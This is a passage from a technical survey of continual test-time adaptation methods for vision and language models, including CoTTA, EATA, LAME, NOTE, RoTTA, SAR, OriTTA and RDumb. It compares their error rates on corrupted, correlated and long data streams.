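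Restoring weights helped more later in the sequence. It made the results slightly worse on the second and third corruptions, raising the error on impulse noise from 26.0 to 26.6 per cent, but it lowered the error on the contrast corruption from 13.6 to 10.6 per cent. CoTTA's final error was 16.2 per cent, compared with 18.6 per cent for Tent with resets, even though CoTTA had no signal of when the corruption changed.

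On CIFAR-100-C, CoTTA had a higher error than Tent on the first corruption, Gaussian noise (40.1 per cent against 37.2). Its error was 2.0 points lower than that of batch statistics on this corruption and 7.7 points lower on the last, which Wang and Fink's group take as evidence that it kept learning from earlier images. Its average error was 32.5 per cent.

### Fog, night, rain and snow, ten times over

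The road-scene experiment tests whether a model can handle earlier conditions when they return. The network received 400 images each of fog, night, rain and snow, one at a time, and then the same sequence nine more times. Higher scores are better.

| Overlap score (%) | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 69.1 | 40.3 | 59.7 | 57.8 |
| Tent, round 1 | 69.0 | 40.2 | 60.1 | 57.3 |
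| Tent, round 10 | 61.8 | 29.8 | 51.9 | 47.8 |
| CoTTA, round 1 | 70.9 | 41.2 | 62.4 | 59.7 |
| CoTTA, round 10 | 70.8 | 41.0 | 62.8 | 59.7 |

In the first round, Tent was within half a point of the unadapted network in every condition, but by the last it had lost 7.3 points in fog and 10.5 at night. The decline was slow enough that a short test would have missed it, and harder data cannot explain it because the images are the same in every round.

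CoTTA's scores hardly changed over the ten rounds, averaging 58.6 per cent, against 56.7 for the unadapted network and 52.3 for Tent. The slow teacher cannot explain this stability, because after 16,000 updates the original weights make up almost none of its average. Random restoration, which continually puts source weights back into the student, is the more likely reason. It may also limit what CoTTA can gain, since seeing the same images ten times brought almost no improvement. The method also needs a lot of computation, because the teacher processes copies of low-confidence images at seven scales, with flips.

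### EATA: choosing images and protecting weights

*Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced EATA, which keeps Tent's loss and its small set of adjustable parameters. EATA changes which images the model learns from and how far those parameters can move.

Niu and Wu's group had found that adapting to images with very high entropy could make the model worse, so EATA ignores any image with entropy above a threshold $E_0$. It also skips images whose predictions resemble the recent average, because they would repeat much the same update. The weight of an image in the loss is

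$$S(x)=\begin{cases}e^{E_0-H(x)} & \text{if } H(x)<E_0 \text{ and } \cos\big(p(x),m\big)<\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $H(x)$ is the entropy of the prediction $p(x)$, $m$ is a moving average of earlier predictions, the cosine measures their similarity, and $\epsilon$ is a second threshold. $E_0$ is 0.4 times the largest possible entropy, or about 2.76 for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An image with entropy 3 therefore has no effect on the model, while one with entropy 1 counts about 5.8 times as much as it would in Tent, provided it passes the similarity test.

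On ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, the entropy filter lowered the error from Tent's 71.6 per cent to 65.7. Adding the similarity filter lowered it only to 65.0, but reduced the number of images used for gradient steps from 26,694 to 19,121, out of 50,000. Since the remaining images get more weight than they do in Tent, Niu and colleagues checked whether a higher learning rate would help Tent as much, and found that it made Tent worse at severity 5.

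To limit forgetting, EATA adds a penalty for moving important parameters away from their source values $\theta_i^S$:

$$L=S(x)\,H(x)+\beta\sum_i\omega_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^S)^2,$$

$$\omega_i=\frac{1}{Q}\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f_{\theta^S}(x_q),\hat y_q\big)}{\partial\theta_i^S}\right)^2 .$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $\omega_i$ measures a parameter's importance. To calculate $\omega_i$, the method has the source model label $Q$ images that resemble its training data, then measures how strongly the cross-entropy CE between the model's output and its own label $\hat y_q$ responds to each parameter. This estimates the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a model's predictions are to its parameters. Unlike CoTTA's random restoration, which treats all weights alike, the penalty lets unimportant parameters adapt freely.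 A parameter with a large $\omega_i$ can move only a little before the penalty outweighs the benefit.

### The data EATA needs

EATA needs unlabelled images from the source distribution before adaptation starts, but it doesn't need labels or the original training images. Niu and colleagues used 2,000 images and found results were stable with 300 or more. They suggest collecting these images from the test stream with a program that detects unfamiliar inputs. For example, a car could save frames in clear weather, but it would have no suitable frames if it were first used in fog.

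According to *RDumb* (2023), EATA's published code calculates the importance weights from clean ImageNet validation images, which contradicts the claim that the method has no access to the training distribution during use. ImageNet-C is made from these same images, so the code may use uncorrupted versions of test images, though without labels. Maharana's survey lists EATA as a method that needs information computed on source data.

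### Tent and EATA without resets

Niu and colleagues also ran the ImageNet-C corruptions in sequence without resets, and measured accuracy on clean images after each one. They let the models adapt to the clean images during this check, so the results reflect damage that further adaptation could not repair. After three corruptions, Tent's accuracy fell rapidly towards zero on both clean and corrupted images, while EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to its original level. Averaged over the 15 corruptions, EATA's published errors are 52.2 per cent with resets and 52.0 without.

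The filter and the penalty appear to have different effects. In tests on Gaussian noise, leaving out the penalty made little difference to accuracy on corrupted images but considerably lowered it on clean ones. But the main comparison without resets is between the complete method and Tent, so it does not show whether the filter alone would have prevented the collapse.

Tent did not collapse in the CoTTA experiments on ImageNet-C, probably because the streams were shorter. Without resets, it averaged 66.5 per cent error over ten orderings of the corruptions, compared with 72.1 per cent for batch statistics and 63.0 per cent for CoTTA. Maharana and colleagues give 5,000 images per corruption for the protocol that CoTTA introduced, or 75,000 in the full sequence. Niu and colleagues used 50,000 per corruption, so Tent had seen 150,000 images by the end of the third corruption. Later work used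 much longer streams, and *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) brings back resets, applying them selectively.

In Maharana's comparison on CIFAR-10-C, EATA had an error of 17.8 per cent, between those of Tent with resets and CoTTA. RMT, a teacher–student method from 2023 that also uses a small amount of source data, had the lowest error with the same network, at 13.9 per cent.

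### From images to text

In *CTTA-T*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied the setting to language. Their main test was question answering, in which a model finds the answer to a question in a passage. They trained a multilingual model on English questions, then gave it streams of seven or eleven tasks. The tasks included trivia, questions in Chinese, Arabic and Spanish, and questions with typing, speech-recognition or translation errors. They also tested a version of the model with extra training for robustness. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the reference exactly, averaged over six task orders.

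| Exact matches (%) | Standard model | Robustly trained model |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.23 | 58.45 |
| Tent | 26.81 | 43.01 |
| CoTTA | 39.09 | 53.90 |
| CTTA-T | 55.86 | 59.41 |

Tent and CoTTA both did worse than leaving the model unadapted. CoTTA's results with the standard model also depended heavily on the order of the tasks. It scored 53.81 per cent in one order, slightly better than no adaptation, and 15.99 per cent in another. Part of the problem may be the altered copies, which Liu and colleagues made by randomly deleting or replacing words or parts of words instead of using CoTTA's image operations. These changes can alter the meaning of a question, whereas blurring a photograph usually does not change what it shows.

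CTTA-T keeps the teacher and student but changes how they learn. When the teacher's prediction is uncertain, the teacher makes several predictions with parts of the network randomly switched off. CTTA-T adjusts the teacher's label based on how much these predictions agree, or discards the input if they agree too little. The teacher also learns faster from the student when the text's features seem to have shifted, and CTTA-T randomly restores the teacher's weights instead of the student's.

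Restoration was the most important part of CTTA-T. With the standard model, the method scored 55.86 per cent with restoration and 47.63 per cent without it, which is worse than no adaptation. Replacing the teacher's variable learning rate with a fixed one lowered the score by only half a point. The complete method improved on the two unadapted models by 1.6 and 1.0 points. It took about 0.04 seconds per question, compared with 0.03 without adaptation and 0.2 for CoTTA.

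Liu and colleagues also tested text classification, using a model trained to judge whether English film reviews were positive or negative. The stream began with more film reviews and continued with reviews in English, Chinese, Arabic, Spanish, Japanese and Russian. The unweighted average accuracy across the seven datasets is 67.8 per cent without adaptation, 63.7 with CoTTA and 70.7 with CTTA-T. The paper's averages are about three points higher, perhaps because they give more weight to the larger datasets. Three-quarters of CTTA-T's improvement came from the Japanese reviews, where accuracy rose from 44.1 to 59.3 per cent. Its average gain on the other six datasets was 0.9 points.

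## Correlated, mixed and very small batches, 2022–2026

CoTTA's CIFAR experiments changed the corruption over time but still used batches with a representative sample of the classes. Cameras and sensors rarely supply such batches. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) reordered CIFAR-10-C so that images of the same class arrived close together, and CoTTA's error rose from 17.8 to 75.5 per cent. The unadapted network's error was 42.3 per cent in either order.

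### How an unbalanced batch distorts normalisation

Suppose a feature is +1 for images of class A and −1 for images of class B. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so normalising leaves both values unchanged. In a batch of nine As and one B, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.6. Normalising then turns A's value into $(1-0.8)/0.6\approx0.33$ and B's into −3. If a share $p$ of the batch belongs to class A, the two values become

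$$A:\ \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}},\qquad B:\ -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}.$$

A's value shrinks as A makes up more of the batch. If the batch contains only A, every image equals the mean, so the layer outputs zero.

Real features also vary within a class, which makes the problem worse. If the values for A have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a batch containing only A has roughly the same mean and standard deviation. The layer then normalizes an image with a value of 0.95 to about −0.5, which is on B's side of zero. This magnifies a small difference between images of A until it looks like a difference between classes.

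Unbalanced batches also cause entropy minimisation to go wrong, even if the normalisation statistics are correct. Boudiaf, Mueller and colleagues (2022), in *Parameter-free Online Test-time Adaptation*, illustrate this with a stream whose first two batches contain only one of two classes. Entropy minimisation makes the model more confident on these images by moving the decision boundary away from them. When the other class appears, the boundary has already moved past its images, so the model mislabels them.

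Entropy falls throughout this process, so an engineer without labels sees nothing wrong. Boudiaf's group tried three learning rates on batches grouped by class. The model collapsed at two of them, but one could not tell which two from the entropy curves.

### LAME: correcting predictions without changing weights

Boudiaf and colleagues wanted a method that would work without knowledge of the stream. They chose each method's settings once, by its average accuracy over 12 validation streams, and kept them fixed for seven test streams. Four test streams were shuffled, and two of these had very unequal class frequencies. The other three were correlated. One presented ImageNet-V2 images class by class, and two grouped the frames of real videos.

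Tent was highly sensitive to these settings. When the researchers tuned it for one validation stream and ran it on another, accuracy fell to as much as 66 points below that of the unadapted model.

Their own method, LAME (Laplacian Adjusted Maximum-likelihood Estimation), leaves the network unchanged and corrects its predictions for each batch. Let $q_i$ be the network's class probabilities for image $i$, $z_i$ the corrected probabilities, and $w_{ij}$ the similarity between the features of images $i$ and $j$. LAME minimises

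$$\sum_i \mathrm{KL}(z_i\,\|\,q_i)-\sum_{i,j}w_{ij}\,z_i^{\top}z_j .$$

The first term keeps the corrected probabilities close to the originals, while the second rewards similar images for having the same label. The algorithm repeats this update until the values settle:

$$z_{ik}\ \propto\ q_{ik}\exp\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\,z_{jk}\Big).$$

For example, suppose the network gives an image probabilities of 0.45 for car and 0.55 for truck. The image has two neighbours, each with a similarity of 0.5 and probabilities of 0.9 for car and 0.1 for truck. The first update multiplies the image's car probability by $e^{0.9}$ and its truck probability by $e^{0.1}$. After rescaling, the probabilities are about 0.65 for car and 0.35 for truck, so the label changes from truck to car.

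LAME benefits from correlation because neighbouring images in a correlated batch often share a class. It raised accuracy by an average of 6.7 points on the three correlated test streams. On shuffled streams with balanced classes it did not help, and at worst its accuracy was about half a point below the unadapted model's. A shuffled batch of 64 images from 1,000 classes contains few images of the same class, so nearest neighbours probably often belong to different classes.

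The table gives average accuracy over all seven test streams, in batches of 16. The two ResNet-50s differ only slightly in training. All the methods kept the settings chosen for the first ResNet-50.

| Accuracy (%) | Original ResNet-50 | Torchvision's ResNet-50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 52.1 | 53.4 | 67.7 |
| Tent | 49.7 | 28.5 | 54.0 |
| LAME | 55.7 | 57.7 | 71.2 |

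LAME also took about half as long as Tent and used about half the memory, because it computes no gradients. But it learns nothing from one batch to the next. If fog makes the features of cars and trucks overlap, LAME cannot separate them by comparing neighbours, even after many foggy batches.

ROID, a method from 2024, combines weight updates with a different correction of the predictions, which the survey by Wang, Luo and colleagues describes. It estimates class frequencies from the average prediction $\hat p$ over a batch, then smooths them:

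$$\bar p=\frac{\hat p+\gamma}{1+\gamma N_c},$$

where $N_c$ is the number of classes and $\gamma$ sets the amount of smoothing. With two classes and an average prediction of (0.9, 0.1), a $\gamma$ of 0.1 gives (0.83, 0.17), which still favours the common class. With $\gamma=10$, the result is (0.52, 0.48). ROID smooths strongly when the classes in a batch seem balanced, so that the correction does not favour any of them.

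### NOTE: normalising each image and balancing a memory

Gong and colleagues wanted a model to keep learning from a correlated stream. They built such streams from CIFAR images by dividing each stream into time slots and splitting each class's images among the slots in random proportions drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. The distribution's concentration parameter, $\delta$, controls how evenly a class spreads over time.

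In a simplified version with $T$ slots and the same parameter $\delta$ for each, the probability that two images of a class fall in the same slot is

$$\frac{\delta+1}{T\delta+1}.$$

With ten slots, this is 0.11 for $\delta=10$, close to the 0.10 of an even spread. It rises to 0.18 for $\delta=1$ and 0.55 for $\delta=0.1$, so a small $\delta$ concentrates most of a class in a few slots. Gong's group used $\delta=0.1$ in their main tests. For ImageNet-C, which has only 50 images per class for each corruption, they instead sorted the images by class.

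NOTE replaces batch normalisation with a layer that treats each image separately. For each feature, the layer compares the image's mean $\tilde\mu$, taken over $L$ positions, with the stored mean $\bar\mu$. Chance alone would make them differ by about $s=\bar\sigma/\sqrt L$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the stored standard deviation. The layer ignores differences of up to $4s$ and corrects only for the excess:

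$$\mu=\bar\mu+\psi(\tilde\mu-\bar\mu),\qquad \psi(d)=\mathrm{sign}(d)\,\max(|d|-4s,\,0).$$

It treats the variance in the same way. If a feature has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and the image has 64 positions, $4s$ is 0.5. An image with a mean of 1.7 keeps the stored mean of 2, while a foggy image with a mean of 1 gets a corrected mean of 1.5. The other images in the batch don't affect the result.

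For learning, NOTE keeps a memory of 64 images. Once the memory is full, a new image replaces a random image of the most common class in memory, unless the new image's predicted class is the most common. In that case, it may replace an image of its own predicted class, with a probability that falls as more images of that class arrive. After every 64 inputs, NOTE uses the memory to update the normalisation layers' stored statistics and takes one entropy-minimisation step on their scales and shifts. It predicts each input without waiting for a batch.

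The table compares error rates at severity 5. The other methods used batches of 64.

| Error (%) | CIFAR-10-C, correlated | CIFAR-10-C, shuffled | ImageNet-C, sorted by class | ImageNet-C, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 42.3 | 42.3 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| Batch statistics | 73.4 | 21.6 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| Tent | 76.4 | 18.8 | 96.9 | 76.0 |
| CoTTA | 75.5 | 17.8 | 97.0 | 71.5 |
| LAME | 36.2 | 44.1 | 82.7 | 86.3 |
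| NOTE | 21.1 | 20.1 | 80.6 | 70.3 |

Recomputing batch statistics caused most of the increase in error on the correlated CIFAR-10-C stream. Tent's gradient step added another 3.0 points, although it reduced error by 2.8 points when the images were shuffled.

NOTE's results hardly depended on the order of the stream, but on shuffled CIFAR-10-C it made more errors than Tent and CoTTA, and on shuffled CIFAR-100-C its error was 46.4 per cent, against Tent's 40.3. Gong's group also tried assuming that the stream was well mixed, and trained directly on incoming batches with a learning rate ten times higher. This lowered NOTE's error to 17.6 per cent on CIFAR-10-C and 41.0 on CIFAR-100-C, but raised it to 71.7 on ImageNet-C. An engineer would need to know the order of the stream to choose between these versions.

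Much of NOTE's advantage came from its new normalisation layers, before any adaptation. Installing them lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 42.3 to 24.6 per cent, and adding the memory and updates lowered it to 21.1 per cent on the correlated stream. Balancing the predicted classes in the memory contributed little. A memory that sampled the stream evenly over time, without balancing classes, reached 20.5 per cent on that stream, slightly better than the full method, though it was 1.2 points worse on CIFAR-100-C.

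The new layers also have to be present during source training. For ImageNet, Gong and colleagues put them into a pretrained network and trained it for another 30 passes over the clean labelled images. NOTE is therefore not a fully test-time adaptation method.

Gong's group also tested naturally correlated streams. One used real driving sequences from KITTI, with synthetic rain and each frame cropped to its largest object. The unadapted network had an error of 12.3 per cent. Tent raised this to 39.6 and CoTTA to 35.4, while NOTE lowered it to 10.9. NOTE's small gain is uncertain, because its results varied by several points between runs. Its gain was larger in recognising activities such as walking from body-worn motion sensors, where it reduced the error from 62.6 to 51.0 per cent.

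### RoTTA: correlated classes under changing conditions

In *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, Yuan, Xie and Li (2023) combined changing conditions and correlated classes, which earlier research had treated as separate problems. The two can occur together, as when a car drives into fog and into a crowded street at the same time. Their streams pass through a sequence of domains and use Dirichlet proportions with $\delta=0.1$ to cluster the classes within it. They named the setting practical test-time adaptation and their method RoTTA.

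RoTTA works with an ordinary batch normalisation network and needs no special source training. It starts from the source statistics and gradually updates them from a class-balanced memory:

$$\mu_g\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\mu_g+\alpha\,\mu_{\mathrm{mem}},\qquad \sigma_g^2\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_g^2+\alpha\,\sigma_{\mathrm{mem}}^2 .$$

In the example with classes A and B, a memory with equal numbers of samples from each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The layer can therefore preserve the difference between the classes even when the stream contains only A.

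A balanced memory can become outdated when conditions change. If the car last saw a bicycle in fog, that image may still represent bicycles after nightfall. RoTTA gives each stored image a score based on its age $A$ and the entropy $U$ of its prediction:

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-A/N}}+\frac{U}{\log C},$$

where $N$ is the memory's capacity and $C$ the number of classes. When it needs space, RoTTA takes it from the most common classes and prefers to discard images with high scores. The age term runs only from 0.5 to 1, while the entropy term runs from 0 to 1, so uncertainty can outweigh age. A new image with 60 per cent of the maximum entropy scores 1.10. A fully confident image of age $3N$ scores only 0.95, so RoTTA would keep the older image.

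Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that some old or unreliable images remain in memory because class balance takes priority. RoTTA therefore gives older images less weight in training and, like CoTTA, uses a slowly changing teacher. The class balance depends on predicted labels, so if the model starts misclassifying cars as trucks, the memory slots for trucks fill with cars and the statistics become biased again.

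RoTTA's average error was 5.9 points lower than the best competing method's on CIFAR-10-C and 5.5 points lower on CIFAR-100-C. The gain was only 2.2 points on DomainNet, which contains photographs, paintings, sketches and other styles of image. These gains are over other adaptation methods, which may do worse than no adaptation. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023), which extends RoTTA, reported an average DomainNet error of 77.3 per cent without adaptation and 96.4 per cent with batch statistics. Tent's error was 99.5 per cent for a model trained on clip art.

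### SAR: replacing the normalisation layer, then preventing collapse

The memories in NOTE and RoTTA reduce the bias in normalisation statistics. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, instead recommended networks whose normalisation does not depend on the batch. They studied three kinds of stream on ImageNet-C: those that mix all 15 corruptions, those whose class frequencies change over time, and those with batches as small as one image. They traced much of test-time adaptation's failure in all three to batch normalisation.

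Small batches make the statistics noisy and unbalanced ones bias them, but mixed corruptions are also a problem because no single mean and variance suits them all. Suppose a feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1 in clear images, and mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 in foggy ones. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.94. A clear value of 3 and a foggy value of 1.5 are each one standard deviation above their own mean, so both should become +1, but normalizing them with the batch's statistics gives about 1.6 and 0.

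Group normalisation and layer normalisation avoid all three problems because they compute their statistics within a single image. In Niu and colleagues' tests, Tent and test-time training were more stable on networks with these layers, but Tent could still collapse. On images with Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 with group normalisation adapted well at severity 3, but at severity 5 it ended up giving almost every image the same label. The gradient grew suddenly as the collapse began, then shrank almost to zero, as expected once the model was certain of every prediction.

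SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimisation) tries to prevent the large gradients. Filtering images by gradient size would require a different threshold for each network and corruption, so SAR filters them by entropy instead, as EATA does, which removes some of those with large gradients. For the rest, it looks for weights where a small change does not raise the entropy much:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho} H(x;\theta+\epsilon),\qquad \hat\epsilon\approx\rho\,\frac{\nabla_\theta H}{\|\nabla_\theta H\|_2}.$$

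SAR computes the gradient and temporarily moves the adjustable weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises entropy fastest. It computes a second gradient there and uses it to update the original weights. If the entropy changes little around the current weights, a single misleading image should do less damage. As a last resort, SAR restores the original weights when the average entropy becomes very low, since a collapsed model almost always makes low-entropy predictions.

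*Adapt in the Wild* tests the parts separately and finds that the filter and the second gradient together keep adaptation stable in nearly all cases. The exceptions occur with a vision transformer, on snow and frost when classes are unbalanced and on frost when the batch size is one.

### Batches of one with retained weights

SAR and MEMO can both adapt to a single image. MEMO then restores the source weights, whereas SAR keeps its updated weights for the next image. SAR can therefore adapt to a condition such as fog over thousands of images, but a bad update also affects its later predictions.

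*The Batch Size Can Be One* (Hwang, Oh and colleagues, October 2026) compared seven methods that adapt to one image at a time and keep the updated weights. It tested batch normalisation networks on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and a group normalisation ResNet-50 and a vision transformer on ImageNet-C. The images arrived either shuffled or with each class in one uninterrupted block. Half of the runs restored the source weights at the start of each corruption. The paper calls these runs "episodic", but on ImageNet-C the weights were still reset only every 50,000 images. The other half went through all 15 corruptions without a reset.

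Their own method, OriTTA, aims to avoid both batch statistics and entropy minimisation. Before the stream starts, it uses the frozen classifier to set a target for each class. Let $w_c$ be the classifier's weight vector for class $c$ and $\bar w$ the average of these vectors. The common part $\bar w$ changes every class score equally and so never affects a prediction. OriTTA removes it and places the target at

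$$\mu_c=\omega+s\,v_c,\qquad v_c=\frac{w_c-\bar w}{\|w_c-\bar w\|}.$$

The new origin $\omega$ is a point where the class scores are nearly equal, close to the centre of the model's typical features. To find that centre without source data, OriTTA generates one artificial image per class by adjusting its pixels until the source model classifies it as that class with high confidence. The distance $s$ is how far these images' features typically lie from $\omega$.

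As images arrive, OriTTA learns only from those whose features lie in a cone around the direction of their predicted class and are among the closest 20 per cent to its target. It pulls those features towards the class direction and limits their distance from $\omega$. This is still self-training, because the predicted class determines the target. Removing the loss that pulls features towards the class direction lowered accuracy on the class-blocked ImageNet-C stream from 49.0 to 35.1 per cent.

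OriTTA also stores one image per class and regularly pulls the stored features back to their targets, to protect classes absent from the stream. After every 200 images, it classifies the stored images again and restores the source weights if more than a quarter receive the same label. A long run of pedestrians does not trigger a reset, because the memory still holds only one pedestrian image.

The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-C with the group normalisation ResNet-50. DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen are entropy-based methods from 2024, 2025 and 2026.

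| Accuracy (%), one image at a time | Reset at each corruption, shuffled | Reset at each corruption, class blocks | No reset between corruptions, shuffled | No reset between corruptions, class blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 24.1 | 24.9 | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| EATA, without its forgetting penalty | 38.2 | 30.8 | 27.3 | 7.6 |
| SAR | 35.9 | 35.9 | 12.7 | 21.6 |
| DeYO | 42.9 | 43.2 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
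| ReCAP | 46.9 | 46.3 | 13.9 | 10.9 |
| SaTeen | 45.2 | 44.9 | 10.8 | 11.8 |
| OriTTA | 49.6 | 49.0 | 40.8 | 42.0 |

Resetting at each corruption affected most methods much more than class order did. Group normalisation computes its statistics separately for each image, so a block of one class could not distort them. EATA was the main exception, losing 7.4 points on class blocks even with resets.

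Averages can also hide occasional collapses. Hwang and colleagues ran the fog test 100 times, each time starting from the source weights and using a different shuffled order. Accuracy fell below 5 per cent in 66 runs for DeYO, 62 for SaTeen and 33 for ReCAP. EATA, SAR and OriTTA did not collapse in any run and averaged 46.2, 33.2 and 59.0 per cent.

OriTTA had the highest average accuracy in all 16 combinations of network, class order and reset rule, but its lead on the vision transformer was only 0.4 to 1.3 points. SAR's accuracy on the vision transformer depended on class order. With resets at each corruption, it reached 57.8 per cent on shuffled images, against 51.0 for Tent, but 44.6 per cent on class blocks, against 51.1 for Tent.

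Much of OriTTA's advantage over SAR in the longest runs came from detecting collapse. On class blocks with no reset between corruptions, adding OriTTA's detector to SAR raised SAR's accuracy from 21.6 to 38.5 per cent, close to OriTTA's 42.0. SAR's own recovery fired about 9,000 times per run, but the published code restored the weights saved at the start of the current corruption, which were already damaged. With resets at each corruption, the detector raised SAR's accuracy by only 0.4 points, leaving it nearly 13 points behind OriTTA.

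CoTTA's accuracy fell to about chance on all four networks. It had stayed stable on road scenes with one image per batch, but there each image supplies thousands of pixel predictions. Hwang's group also kept CoTTA's published settings, which may suit only larger batches. Batch normalisation cannot be the whole explanation, because CoTTA also failed on the vision transformer.

Long blocks of one class did the most harm to the classes that were absent. With resets at each corruption, removing the term that protects stored classes made OriTTA's results 0.8 points worse on ImageNet-C, which has 50 images per block, and 1.4 points worse on CIFAR-100-C, which has 100. On CIFAR-10-C, which has 1,000, results were 8.0 points worse, and the detector fired 37 times per run instead of once every two runs.

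The methods still differed with larger batches. Hwang and colleagues tried batches from 1 to 64 images, using the ResNet-50 with resets at each corruption. OriTTA's accuracy varied by at most 0.8 points, and DeYO, ReCAP and SaTeen gained little from larger batches. EATA gained six points on shuffled images, but its accuracy fell below 20 per cent on class blocks with batches of 4 to 8. Each method had its own rule for changing the learning rate with batch size, so these results do not isolate the effect of batch size.

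Hwang's group also gave up some accuracy to keep OriTTA stable. On class blocks, a simpler optimiser raised average accuracy from 49.0 to 50.9 per cent, but the group rejected it because results varied more between runs and the learning rate would have needed tuning for each network. All of the group's tests used synthetic corruptions, so the results do not show how OriTTA would perform in real fog or on a real sequence of video frames.

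Recomputing batch statistics, a much simpler method, can still do better when a large, representative batch is available. On shuffled CIFAR-10-C without resets between corruptions, OriTTA reached 73.7 per cent accuracy from single images, while EATA reached 57.0 and SAR 56.0. In the CoTTA experiments, what appears to be the same network had reached 79.6 per cent with recomputed batch statistics alone.

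## Long streams and the case for resetting, 2023–2026

In the longest of the one-image-at-a-time tests by Hwang and colleagues, each model adapted to 750,000 images without a scheduled reset. A camera running at thirty frames a second captures that many in about seven hours. Over weeks of driving, a decline too slow to show in such a test could leave a car's network performing worse than if it had never adapted. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues ran streams ten times as long and found that most methods ended up performing worse than the unadapted model. Their remedy was to reset the model at regular intervals, discarding everything it had learned during adaptation. Researchers have since tried to improve on this by keeping some of what the model learned.

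### Continuously Changing Corruptions

The usual long test ran the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions one after another at severity 5. Press and colleagues saw three problems with it. The test was too short to show whether a declining method would level off or keep falling. The corruptions differed in difficulty, so a drop in accuracy could reflect harder images. Every change between corruptions was abrupt, whereas some real changes, such as day turning to night, are gradual.

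Their benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), applies two corruptions to every image. One weakens while the other strengthens, in steps of 0.25 on a severity scale from 0 to 5. To keep the difficulty constant, the group first measured how well a fixed ResNet-50 classified 5,000 images under each combination of corruptions and severities, which took 463 million corrupted images. A program then finds a path from one corruption to the next that keeps this accuracy close to a chosen level: 34 per cent for CCC-Easy, 17 for CCC-Medium and 2 for CCC-Hard.

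At each step of the path, the program draws 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 photographs from the ImageNet validation set, then crops, flips and corrupts them. When the first corruption has faded out, a third starts to replace the second. A path in CCC-Medium has 34 steps on average, so at 2,000 images per step, moving from one corruption to the next takes about 68,000 images. A full run has 7.5 million images, or about 117,000 batches of 64. There are 27 runs, one for each combination of three difficulties, three speeds and three corruption orders.

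### Which methods fell below the unadapted model

Press and colleagues say a method has collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted network. This definition is looser than one that requires the network to give nearly every input the same few labels. The table gives the accuracies they report for a ResNet-50.

| Accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C in sequence | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
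|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA without its penalty | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Three further methods fell below the unadapted network's accuracy at all three levels. CoTTA and EATA without its penalty both appeared to work on the shorter stream, where they reached roughly double the unadapted network's accuracy or more. Recomputing batch statistics never lowered accuracy below that of the unadapted network, because it carries nothing over from one batch to the next.

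EATA was the only published method that kept updating weights and stayed above the baseline at every level, but not on every network. With a vision transformer on CCC-Medium, it scored 38.5 per cent, against 42.0 without adaptation, and strengthening its penalty lowered the score further. The comparison may have somewhat disadvantaged EATA, because Press's group computed EATA's importance weights from the first 2,000 images of the corrupted stream instead of source-like images.

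A small dataset can hide the problem altogether. On an endlessly repeated CIFAR-10-C, Tent had not collapsed after 100 million images.

### RDumb and the choice of interval

RDumb uses EATA's loss without the penalty and restores the source weights every 1,000 steps, or every 64,000 images at 64 images per step. It needs no source data and no signal that conditions have changed. It reached 50.2 per cent on the vision transformer where EATA had failed.

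RDumb's average lead over EATA did not hold for every network. Of nine networks, RDumb beat EATA on seven in CCC-Medium but only five in CCC-Hard. On one transformer in CCC-Hard, it scored 8.0 per cent, below the unadapted network's 9.3. On the ordinary ImageNet-C sequence, EATA with a much weaker penalty matched RDumb at 46.7 per cent. But the same weak penalty cut EATA's accuracy on CCC-Hard from 8.7 to 3.8 per cent, so an engineer would have to know how hard the stream would be before choosing the penalty.

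The method works because its loss adapts quickly. On corruptions held out for tuning, accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 steps, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. A reset therefore costs a short period of relearning and removes a longer period of decline. Let $C$ be the accuracy lost while relearning, added up over steps, and let $h$ be the rate at which accumulated harm lowers accuracy. With a reset every $T$ steps, the average accuracy is roughly

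$$\bar a(T)\approx a^*-\frac{C}{T}-\frac{hT}{2},\qquad T_{\text{best}}=\sqrt{\frac{2C}{h}},$$

where $a^*$ is the accuracy with neither cost. A long interval spreads the cost of relearning over more steps but lets harm build up for longer. Press and colleagues measured the following on the held-out corruptions:

| Steps between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
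| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

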